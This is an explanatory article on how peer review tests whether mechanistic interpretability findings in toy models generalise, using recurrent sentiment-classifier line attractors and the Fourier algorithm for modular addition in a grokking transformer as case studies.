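# Peer review of mechanistic interpretability: testing whether findings in toy models generalise

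## How interpretability papers are reviewed and what "general" can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its inputs into outputs. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic steps, and training adjusts the numbers in it (the weights) until the outputs are right. Developers design the training but do not write the resulting procedure, so researchers have to work it out from the weights. Some of the field's most complete explanations are of toy models, which are small networks trained on simple and usually synthetic tasks. Researchers who have explained one toy model often suggest that other networks work the same way. Peer reviewers, later researchers and outside commenters have tested that suggestion, with mixed results.

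### From a trained network to a mechanism

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into decomposition, description and validation. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypotheses. If a test fails, they change the decomposition or the hypothesis and try again. The paper defines understanding ambitiously, as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

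In this literature, a mechanism is the series of steps by which a network gets from input to output, described in terms of the network's parts. A circuit is the subset of parts said to carry out a given behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a circuit as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the routes by which information passes between them.

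Researchers start with toy models partly because the analysis is laborious and a small network keeps it manageable. They also know the exact rule behind the data and can often run the network on every possible input. Training many copies takes little compute. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained one of their networks from 50 different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. Researchers cannot study large language models this thoroughly. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), they have found circuits for narrow behaviours in such models, but a comprehensive analysis of broader behaviour remains difficult.

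Chughtai and colleagues argue that the case for studying small models depends on whether different networks learn similar mechanisms. If they do, findings in small models will carry over to the large ones people use. If they do not, small models may still teach some general principles, but the field should put its effort into automated tools that work directly on large models.

Researchers test a proposed mechanism by intervening on the network and observing the effect. One method is ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component. If the behaviour gets worse, the component was necessary for it. Researchers can also overwrite everything outside the circuit, and if the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient. In a network trained to combine permutations of five objects, Chughtai and colleagues found that removing the parts their explanation picked out destroyed performance,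 while removing the parts it classed as noise did no harm and often helped.

Activation patching is a finer instrument. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that call for different answers, copies one component's activity from the second run into the first, and checks how far the output moves towards the second answer. With M standing for some measure of the output, a common score is

recovery = (M_patched − M_1) / (M_2 − M_1)

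Suppose the measure is 2 on the first input, 10 on the second and 8 after the copying. Recovery is then 6/8, or 0.75, so the component accounts for much of the difference between the two inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that this score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and can become extremely large when the two starting values are close. They also report that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour. One reason is redundancy, since ablating one component may change very little if another can do the same job.

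Ablation and patching both operate inside a single trained network. A circuit can pass every such test and still be peculiar to that network.

### What a claim of generality covers

In an invented example, a researcher trains one small network to judge whether a string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. She finds a single unit whose activity rises by one at each opening bracket and falls by one at each closing bracket. When she ablates the unit, accuracy drops to chance. Her evidence supports the claim that this network counts brackets with one unit.

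The claim "networks trained this way count brackets with one unit" covers training runs the researcher has not yet done. If she trains twenty more copies from new seeds and half of them spread the count over three units, the claim is false as worded, though "networks trained this way count brackets" may still be true. "Networks count brackets" is a much broader claim, which also covers other network architectures, longer strings, and language models trained on text where brackets are incidental. A single network that pairs each bracket with a partner and never keeps a count would be a counterexample.

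Researchers discuss the gap between these sentences in terms of universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same mechanisms. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality from weak universality. Strong universality holds that the same features (internal representations of some property of the input) and the same circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that networks share common principles, but that each implements them in its own, somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. In the bracket example, strong universality would require the single counting unit to appear in all similarly trained models, while weak universality would require only that they all count in some way.

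Chughtai and colleagues' own results favoured the weak form. They report that networks of different architectures, trained on several versions of the task, all used one general algorithm, but that the building blocks each network used, their number and the order in which it learned them changed with the seed and the training settings. They concluded that "interpreting a single network is insufficient for understanding behavior across networks". *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* also favours the weak form over the strong, but it cites Chughtai and colleagues for this, so it should not count as independent evidence. Barez and colleagues draw on a wider set of studies and find support for weak universality in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. They report that the case for strong universality rests mostly on measures of how similar two networks' representations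 are, and that recent studies have found those results fragile.

The weak form gets easier to satisfy as the description gets more abstract. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock face. It reports that networks with different architectures and training runs share one solution, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem (a classical result about recovering a number from its remainders), even though their underlying mechanisms vary. That is a substantive finding, but at a still more abstract level every network that adds correctly "implements addition", which is true but doesn't explain how the network does it. To be testable, a generality claim therefore needs to specify which networks it covers and the level of detail at which they are supposed to agree.

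### From submission to public record

Machine learning researchers publish mainly through annual conferences. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). All three handle their reviews on a website called OpenReview.

ICLR's calendar for its 2027 conference shows the usual sequence. Authors submit a paper without their names by 16 September 2026. Anonymous reviews appear publicly on 29 October. Until 11 November, authors can post a rebuttal (a written reply to the reviews) and upload revised versions, which software compares with the original. Anyone with an account can join the discussion, but outside commenters must give their names. Reviewers then confer privately with the area chair, the researcher overseeing the paper's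 review, and decisions follow on 9 December. Authors whose papers are accepted prepare a final version early in 2027.

A review combines prose with scores. On ICML's 2026 form, reviewers rate soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4 and give an overall recommendation from 1 to 6. They also list key questions, ideally three to five, and explain how the possible answers would change their evaluation. This is a natural place to ask for an experiment to be repeated with other seeds. After the rebuttal, reviewers write a final justification stating whether the reply addressed their main concerns.

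The area chair weighs all this, writes a summary judgement called a meta-review and recommends a decision. At ICLR, senior area chairs keep decisions consistent across area chairs and help decide on borderline papers.

Conferences differ in what a rebuttal may contain, which affects what someone tracing a paper's history can find. NeurIPS (2026) does not let authors submit a revised paper during the response period. They may report new results in their replies, up to 10,000 characters per review, but the decision is still based on the original submission. An experiment added during review may therefore appear in a dated revision at ICLR, while at NeurIPS it appears first in a comment and perhaps later in the final paper.

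ICLR keeps the reviews, comments and submitted versions of every paper online, including rejected and withdrawn ones. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but publishes those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in. Generality claims that failed to convince reviewers are therefore easier to find at ICLR.

The ICLR 2026 scores on OpenReview do not show whether authors' replies persuaded reviewers. In November 2025 a user exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the identities of authors and reviewers for a large share of submissions to the conference. The organisers froze the discussion and, by ICLR's account, reverted the reviews on 28 November. All scores returned to their state before the rebuttals, and newly assigned area chairs had to infer how each discussion would have ended (ICLR, 2026). The round had 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, and ICLR accepted 5,355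 of 19,525 valid submissions (27.4 per cent).

### What a reviewer can ask authors to vary

ICLR reviewers may ask for additional experiments, as long as these are limited in scope and check existing results more thoroughly instead of changing the paper's content. A reviewer who doubts that a mechanism is general can ask for several things.

| What changes | What agreement can show | What it leaves open |
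|---|---|---|
| Seed | The mechanism is not an accident of one set of starting weights | Every other size, architecture and task |
| Task parameters, such as the length of the input | The mechanism does not depend on one special value | Values outside the range tried, and other tasks |
| Depth and width | The mechanism survives more or less capacity | Much larger networks |
| Architecture | The mechanism does not depend on one design | Whether shared data or training settings produce it |
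| Task | The mechanism is reusable | How far the new task differs from the old one in substance |
| Input distribution | The same network relies on the mechanism for unfamiliar inputs | Other networks |
| Metric | The finding does not depend on one way of scoring | Other networks and other inputs |

A new seed is the mildest change to the network itself, so failure is more informative than success. If a mechanism disappears when only the seed changes, there is little reason to expect it in a different architecture. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applied this reasoning to language models with the same architecture and training data. It chose those conditions because they favour universality most, and it treated the result as a rough bound on what to expect under larger changes.

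A failure to generalise is harder to interpret further down the table. A deeper network may use a method that a one-layer network cannot express, in which case the original explanation still holds for one-layer networks and only the wider claim is wrong. A network trained on a new task may lack the mechanism because the task doesn't require it. A researcher who searches the new network only for the old mechanism can report that it is missing without learning what replaced it.

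Changing the metric can reverse a conclusion. Suppose an ablation makes a network much less confident in the right answer, but the right answer still ranks first. The component looks irrelevant if we measure accuracy, which doesn't change. It looks important if we measure loss, which gets worse because it takes confidence into account. Both readings are correct, and readers of a paper that reports only one should know that this was a choice.

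Barez and colleagues complain that interpretability papers often report results on carefully chosen examples or a narrow distribution of inputs, and may leave out the failures. A result that held in seventeen of twenty seeds, with a description of the other three, is more useful to a reviewer than a single clean example. Barez and colleagues also propose measuring agreement by comparing the features or circuits from every pair of seeds and averaging the similarity. The result depends on how similarity is measured. A measure that looks for matching units tests something close to strong universality, and it can give a low score to networks that share an algorithm.

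### How authors can respond

The most direct response is to run the experiment. This is often feasible with a toy model, but authors have little time. The ICLR 2027 calendar allows them two weeks, and the first rebuttal window at NeurIPS 2026 ran from 22 to 27 July. Either window is long enough to run more seeds or test a wider layer on a small network, but often too short to reverse-engineer a new architecture by hand.

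Authors can instead narrow the claim. In the bracket example, "networks count brackets" becomes "one-layer networks trained on this task count brackets". ICLR lets authors change even the title and abstract during the rebuttal. Narrowing limits the claim to what the existing evidence supports, but a reviewer may find the smaller claim less significant.

An author can also argue that the request is out of scope. Whether this is fair depends on what the author claimed. An author who wrote only about one trained network has no duty to explain recurrent networks or language models, and ICLR's limit on additional experiments supports a refusal. The argument is weak if the abstract refers to "neural networks" in general.

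Authors can also acknowledge that the question is a good one and leave it to later work. The general claim then remains a conjecture until someone else investigates it. NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, so this is a respectable response if the paper labels the claim as a conjecture.

Authors may mix these responses in a rebuttal, for example by running more seeds but declining to test a new architecture. Comparing two versions of the paper shows whether they added an experiment or shortened a sentence, but not whether a reviewer caused the change, since authors also revise on their own initiative. Only a rebuttal, a review or an acknowledgement can establish the cause.

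## Recurrent networks for sentiment classification: a request for more tasks

In 2019 five researchers at Google Brain and Stanford reported that networks of several designs classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable in much the same simple way. They had varied the architecture and the dataset, but every task had only two possible answers. Two of them co-wrote a 2020 follow-up that tested tasks with more answers. Both papers study recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced for language. NeurIPS published the peer reviews of the 2019 paper and the authors' reply, so readers can compare what the reviewers asked with what later work found.

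### A line that stores a running total

A recurrent network reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and updates the list at every token:

h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the current token, h_{t−1} is the previous state, and F is the update rule the network learned in training. After the last token, a linear readout turns the final state into a prediction. The state often contains hundreds of numbers, and a researcher learns very little by plotting them one by one.

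In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues instead studied the state as a whole. Their main example was a network trained on Yelp reviews. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in its state across 1,000 test reviews. They then searched for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network's input is zero. They found about 500 for each architecture, and these lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve.

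Such a curve is called a line attractor. A state that strays from it soon returns and then stays in place, so the position along the line can store a quantity. A word such as "amazing" pushes the state towards the positive end and "horrible" towards the negative end, while neutral words barely move it. In effect, the network keeps a running total of positive words minus negative ones, and its prediction depends on where the state is when the text ends.

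For this to work, the network has to remember early words until the end of the review. Maheswaranathan and colleagues checked this by approximating the network near each fixed point with a linear system. In a linear system, a push along one of certain special directions is multiplied by a fixed factor λ at each token, and its lifetime in tokens is

τ = |1 / ln|λ||

If λ is 0.5, τ is about 1.4 and the push fades within a few words, while a λ of 0.999 gives a τ of about 1,000. In the Yelp network, the slowest direction had a lifetime of roughly 1,000 tokens, and the next two roughly 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so about 84 per cent of the first word's push along the slowest direction would remain at the end, compared with about 17 per cent along each of the next two. The slowest direction also ran along the line of fixed points, as the explanation requires.

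The linear description has limited faithfulness to the full network's behaviour. It was off by about 10 per cent at each step, the errors built up over a document, and a classifier that used it throughout was much less accurate than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the network, so the authors attributed the lower accuracy to approximation errors rather than to a lack of expressive power in linear models.

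### Four architectures, three datasets and one task

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the update-gate network have gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state is kept at each update. The fourth architecture, the "vanilla" recurrent network, has none. The authors trained each on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For comparison, they also trained a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. Test accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

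| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Vanilla | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported a line attractor in nearly all of these combinations. The main exception was a vanilla network on Yelp, which used an unstable oscillation instead. The abstract lists vanilla networks among those that share the mechanism and omits this exception. The main text mentions it only in a parenthesis that refers readers to the supplement. The authors also analysed only the best-performing networks, and they don't report how often a new seed produces a line attractor.

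The accuracies fit the idea that these networks mostly count words. On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four networks. The gated networks clearly beat it only on Yelp, by about two percentage points, and they may have been using word order there. The authors speculated that a further mechanism, which they had not found, handles phrases such as "not bad".

They were cautious about other tasks. They called sentiment analysis representative of tasks that require a network to gather evidence over a long sequence, and thought it "possible" that line attractors would arise in other tasks, though networks might use them differently.

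### The reviews and the reply

The three reviews published by NeurIPS were favourable. Reviewer 1 praised the authors for not overstating their contribution and noted that it was not yet known how the mechanism would work in other settings. They gave the paper 8 out of 10 for significance but only 5 for clarity. Reviewer 2 liked the range of datasets, models and measures.

Reviewer 3 pressed hardest on generality, though within the existing task. The line attractors in some architectures separated positive from negative words more widely than in others, and points on the same line differed in how long they held information. Reviewer 3 suggested using this variation to identify which factors contribute to performance, and asked the authors to show at least what the state does when the network reads "not bad".

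The authors replied that, in response to Reviewer 1, they had added a section of preliminaries, highlighted results that had been buried in paragraphs and expanded several captions. They declined to recast their equations as theorems because most were definitions. On scope, they said they had begun with binary sentiment classification and were working on more tasks.

That answer suggests that someone had asked for more tasks, but none of the published reviews contains such a request. The reply also mentions improvements suggested by Reviewer 2, but there are none in that reviewer's published review. The published text may be incomplete.

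Reviewer 3 then raised the score to 8, writing that the authors had answered the concerns. The NeurIPS meta-review called the work insightful and did not require further tasks. The preprint dates from 25 June 2019, and the authors revised it on 4 December, four days before the conference began. The final text still describes "not bad" as an open question.

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, April 2020) addressed that question with a toy sentiment task in which "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" acted on the next four. A GRU trained on this task again had a line attractor. According to the later multi-class paper, a modifier word moves the state into an additional set of directions, and this processing builds on the line. The network therefore still kept a running total, but this was only part of the mechanism.

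### Three classes make a triangle

The promised work on more tasks appeared in October 2020 and was submitted to ICLR 2021. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks to classify news articles and encyclopedia entries and to predict star ratings and emotion labels. They also made a toy language for each type of task, so that they knew exactly which evidence a network had to collect.

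For three unordered classes, the language has one evidence word per class and one neutral word. The right label is the class with the most evidence words. Suppose a phrase contains three evidence words for class 1, one each for classes 2 and 3, and one neutral word. Its score is (3, 1, 1), and its label is class 1.

Storing all three counts would take three dimensions. The network doesn't need them all, because its last step, the softmax, converts scores into probabilities like this:

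p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3))

Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. For example, (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0) give identical probabilities. Subtracting the average, 5/3, from each score in (3, 1, 1) leaves (4/3, −2/3, −2/3). Scores with their average subtracted always add up to zero, so any two determine the third, and two dimensions are enough.

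The same subtraction shows how each word should move the state. Evidence for class 1 becomes a push of (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), evidence for class 2 a push of (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and evidence for class 3 a push of (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3). These pushes have equal length and lie 120 degrees apart, so they point at the corners of an equilateral triangle. They sum to zero, so one word of each kind brings the state back to the centre.

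The trained networks matched this description closely. More than 97 per cent of the variation in the hidden state lay in two dimensions, and the states filled a triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards its own corner by about the same amount, regardless of where the state was. The fixed points also formed a triangle, with two slow directions, whereas the binary networks had relied mainly on one.

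Arranging the classes on a line would have failed here. With class 2 in the middle and classes 1 and 3 at the ends, two words for class 1 and two for class 3 would cancel out and leave the state at class 2, even though the phrase contains no evidence for that class.

With two classes, the subtraction leaves a single number, which a line can represent. The 2019 line attractor is therefore the simplest case of a more general pattern. For N classes, Aitken and colleagues found a simplex with N − 1 dimensions: a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. They checked the rule on toy data with up to ten classes, averaging over ten sets of starting weights. Networks trained on three categories of real news also produced a triangle, though a less regular one, and GRUs and LSTMs trained on four categories produced a tetrahedron. The update-gate network seemed always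 to produce a flat square for the four news categories, which Aitken and colleagues attributed to correlations in the data.

### Star ratings and the return of the line

Aitken and colleagues found a plane, not a line, in networks that classified Yelp and Amazon reviews by star rating, with either three or five ratings. A line had seemed likely because star ratings are a finer version of the positive-or-negative judgement. The plane's two dimensions corresponded roughly to sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or mild). If the network had kept only one total, "horrible" would have had the same effect as several uses of "poor", but it did not.

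Their first toy data for this case scored words on sentiment alone. For three ratings, this gave mostly a bent line, which did not match the networks trained on real reviews. They then gave each word separate scores for sentiment and intensity. "Good" scores 1 for sentiment and −1/2 for intensity, and "awesome" scores 2 and 1. Two uses of "good" therefore add up to the same sentiment as one "awesome", but the labelling rule gives the first phrase four stars and the second five. Networks trained on this version formed a plane. This match shows that two scores are enough to produce the plane, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because they designed this version after seeing the real networks.

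The line did come back when the authors increased L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. A high enough penalty flattened the plane into a line but reduced accuracy. The network then kept a single sentiment total and divided the line into five sections, one for each rating. An even higher penalty removed the line too. The shape therefore depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the task and the data, so a claim about "networks trained on star ratings" needs to include that strength.

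A high penalty also flattened the tetrahedron for four news categories into a square in all 30 runs, and here the authors reported results for each seed. In 26 runs, sports sat opposite business, the pair whose evidence was most strongly opposed in the training data. In the other four, sports sat opposite science and technology.

Tasks that allow several labels at once changed the geometry again. For two independent labels, the networks used a square, because each label needs its own total. For three labels, networks trained on toy data used a cube, but those trained on three real emotion labels used something close to a plane. The authors suspected this was because few examples had more than one label.

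### What deferring the test cost

On the new tasks, the networks still added up evidence in a few slow directions, but they did not use a line attractor for three news categories or for star ratings. This result favours weak universality. It also shows how much depended on the wording in 2019, because the claim "these networks accumulate evidence" still held, while "these networks use a line attractor" would have been wrong for those two tasks.

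Postponing the test did little harm here, mainly because the authors had presented the extension to other tasks as a possibility. Later researchers can also cite the corrected version. For instance, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) cites the two papers together for the finding of a line in the binary case and a simplex for N classes.

But the reviewers could not ensure that outcome. Once NeurIPS had accepted the paper, the authors had no obligation to finish the work they had mentioned, and the follow-up appeared about sixteen months after the first preprint. The smallest useful test, with three classes and a vocabulary of four words, was far simpler than the review datasets the authors had already used. A reviewer who had asked for that one experiment, instead of more tasks in general, might have got the triangle into the original paper, though this is easier to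 see in hindsight.

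## Modular addition in a one-layer transformer

A small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113 is one of the most thoroughly explained networks in the field. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its algorithm from the weights and used it to explain why such networks generalise long after they fit their training data. They also reported results for new seeds, moduli, depths and amounts of training data. The 2019 sentiment paper did not report results for new seeds. Most of these tests are in the appendices, and they support some of the paper's general statements better than others.

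### The task and the delay

A transformer is the network design behind most current language models. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then carry information from one token to another, and a layer of simple units called neurons processes the result. Finally, the network gives each possible answer a score called a logit.

The network reads two numbers from 0 to 112, a and b, followed by an equals sign. The right answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 60 and 70 give 17. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. It had one layer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and used weight decay, which steadily pulls every weight towards zero.

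The network soon got every training pair right while still failing on the test pairs. After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent. Such a jump, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers trained on several algorithmic tasks. Grokking suggests that the network first memorises the training pairs and later acquires a rule, but accuracy alone doesn't show what the rule is or when the network began to learn it.

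### Addition as rotation

The algorithm places the numbers on a circle. The embedding represents a number a by two values, cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. Here w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Increasing a by 113 adds exactly k full turns, so a and a + 113 land on the same point, as arithmetic modulo 113 requires.

With k = 1, the circle is like a clock face with 113 marks. The number 60 is at 191.2 degrees and 70 is at 223.0 degrees. These angles add up to 414.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 54.2 degrees, the position of 17.

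The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it needs another way to add them. Two trigonometric identities provide one:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and neurons compute the products on the right-hand side. The network then has to compare the sum with every candidate answer c, and a third identity does this:

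cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers. The output weights can therefore store them, and this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Finally, the network adds up the results for several frequencies:

logit(c) = Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c))

Here α_k is the weight given to frequency k. Nanda and colleagues called this procedure Fourier multiplication, and later researchers have also called it the Clock algorithm.

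In exact arithmetic, a single frequency would identify the right answer, but by a very small margin. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts some wrong answer 1/113 of a turn from the right one, where the cosine is about 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. For k = 14, this is the answer that is off by 8, since 14 × 8 = 112. With a margin of less than 0.002, the network would need very large logits to give the right answer a high probability, and weight decay penalises large weights. Adding frequencies together widens the margin, because each puts different wrong answers close to the right one. The sums for three of the frequencies the network used, weighted equally, are as follows.

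| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | −0.418 | −0.41 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | −0.651 | 1.30 |

The second frequency eliminates the answer that is off by 8 but hardly touches the one that is off by 16, which needs the third. (The paper's appendix prints −0.56 for the last cosine. The formula gives −0.65, and the argument works with either.)

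### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Fourier analysis rewrites a list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves of 56 possible frequencies. If a network works with a few circles, its parts should need only a few of these waves. Nanda and colleagues found that the embedding had non-negligible content at only six frequencies, and that later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns and the neurons' activity were also periodic.

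Periodic activity could be a by-product of some other procedure, so they next looked at how the parts fit together. The combined weights from the neurons to the logits lay almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55 per cent. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits over all 12,769 inputs.

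They then examined single neurons. If the network uses the trigonometric identities, a neuron should respond to products of sines and cosines of one frequency. A formula of this kind explained more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and less for the other 79.

The ablations are the most direct evidence of faithfulness, and they show that the five key frequencies were both necessary and sufficient in this network. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the test loss by only 3 per cent from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and accuracy did not change. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than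 guessing at random (about 4.73).

### Measuring progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network was doing during the thousands of epochs when test accuracy barely moved. They looked for progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before an abrupt improvement and are causally linked to it. They built two from the ablations.

Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant term remain in the logits. It shows how well the rule would work by itself at each point in training. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed and everything else is kept. Removing them should barely affect the loss of a network that has memorised these pairs, because memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, but a network that relies on the rule should have a high loss.

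These measures divided the main run into three phases. Until about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs. Excluded loss fell along with training loss, and restricted loss stayed high, so the key frequencies were contributing little. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall as the network moved from memorised answers to the rule. In the last phase, up to about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution, and test loss suddenly dropped. On this account, test performance improves suddenly after the network has built the rule, when the memorised answers stop interfering.

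Both measures depend on hindsight, because a researcher has to know which frequencies the finished network uses. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggested avoiding this by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, but this still assumes a Fourier algorithm. They acknowledged that the measures were specific to small networks on one task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come.

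### What the appendices varied

The evidence so far comes from one training run. The appendices repeat parts of the analysis on other runs and, for many of these, report the share of variance in the logits that a sum of cosines explains. A high share means that the Fourier explanation still fits.

| Change | Did the network grok? | Variance in logits explained |
|---|---|---|
| Four new seeds | Yes | Not given; ablations agreed with the main run |
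| 10 or 20% of pairs for training | No, it never generalised | – |
| 40 or 50% of pairs | Yes | 91 to 95% |
| 60 to 90% of pairs | No, it generalised at once | 96 to 99%, but 64% in the run with 80% of pairs |
| Two layers, five runs | To some degree, with unstable training | 84 to 92% |
| Modulus 53 | Only with weight decay raised from 1 to 5 | 89 to 98% |
| Modulus 109 | Yes | 95 to 99% |
| Modulus 401 | No, it generalised at once or not at all | Not given |
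| Dropout instead of weight decay | Yes, at two of three settings | 71 to 74% or 86 to 89%, by setting |
| L1 penalty instead of weight decay | No | – |
| No regularisation | No | – |

(Dropout switches off random neurons during training. An L1 penalty is a charge on the absolute size of the weights.)

The four new seeds used three or four key frequencies each, compared with five in the main run, and the frequencies differed between runs. For example, one network used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. In each new network, removing the key frequencies made performance worse than chance, and removing all the other frequencies improved performance. All five networks finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but they built the rule and cleaned up at different times. These results support weak universality.

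Nanda and colleagues concluded that every model trained with weight decay that generalised had learned "some variation of the Fourier multiplication algorithm". The phrase "some variation" is broad. The model trained on 80 per cent of the pairs was very accurate, but the sum of cosines left more than a third of the variance in its logits unexplained. The authors discussed the low figures for dropout but not this one. The embeddings of the networks trained with dropout were also not sparse in the Fourier basis, so good performance apparently does not require clean circles in the embedding.

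Grokking appeared in fewer settings than the algorithm did. The main text reports that it "consistently occurs for other architectures and prime moduli", but with modulus 401 the authors could not produce it at any of six weight decay settings. They suggested that 30 per cent of the pairs, about 48,000 examples at that modulus, was too much data. The "other architectures" were two-layer transformers, which changed the depth but not the design. The appendix also states that less weight decay slows grokking, but in the figures printed alongside, grokking takes longer with more weight decay, rising from about 3,000 epochs at a setting of 0.3 to 20,000 at 3.0.

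The authors also trained transformers to add five-digit numbers, continue a repeated sequence, and find the one large number in a list. Each network grokked when trained on only 512 or 700 examples, but not when the supply of examples was effectively unlimited. These experiments support the claim that grokking depends on limited data. They don't test the Fourier algorithm, which suits modular arithmetic, or the three phases, because the authors did not reverse-engineer these networks or define progress measures for them.

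### From an online write-up to a conference paper

Nanda had posted a long account of the project online in August 2022. It already contained the algorithm, most of the evidence for it and the extra tasks, but its main claim was about phase changes, meaning sudden improvements in a capability during training. Nanda argued that grokking appears when a task with a phase change is combined with regularisation and limited data. In passages he labelled as speculative, he suggested that phase changes arise whenever a circuit's parts are useful only in combination, and that the smooth learning curves of large models are the sum of many small phase changes. He noted that he had looked at several models, but not exhaustively.

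The paper reversed this emphasis by putting progress measures in the title and moving the intuitive account of grokking and the argument about circuits to Appendix E. The appendix omits the suggestion about large models' learning curves. The author list grew from two people to five, and the statement of contributions credits Lawrence Chan with analysing how far the results held for other seeds, architectures, moduli and forms of regularisation, which provides most of the final paper's evidence for generality.

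The preprint first appeared in January 2023, and its third version is dated 19 October, after the conference. The abstract on ICLR's page, which lists the paper among the top 25 per cent, is more restrained than the one in that version. In the ICLR abstract, Nanda and colleagues claimed that their measures "precede the grokking phase transition on this task". The later abstract instead describes the three phases and concludes that grokking arises from the gradual strengthening of structured mechanisms. It states this conclusion without the qualification "on this task", although the phases had been measured only on modular addition.

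Nanda later wrote that the submission was his first serious experience of peer review and that he found the academic conventions tedious. He nevertheless thought the process had made the writing, ideas and experiments much better and clearer, although it meant moving some of the more interesting speculation to Appendix E. He largely credited Chan's skill for the improvement and wrote that Chan had done almost all of this work.

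This is good evidence that the paper improved before it appeared at ICLR, but weaker evidence that the reviewers were responsible, because Nanda did not name any experiment that a reviewer had requested. The tests with new seeds and moduli may already have been in the submitted version.

### Later tests of the algorithm

Other researchers have since changed the network and the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) restricted the weights to two or three values. These networks grokked in much the same way and tended to learn similar Fourier-based algorithms, although noise made them harder to interpret.

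*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking still occurs in modular addition when the number of inputs rises from two to three, four or five. Changing the operation makes more difference. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other modular operations, some of which have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with. A measure based on how few frequencies dominate tracked progress well for addition, but multiplication needed one based on whether the waves were mostly sines or mostly cosines. A progress measure derived from one operation may therefore miss learning on closely related operations.

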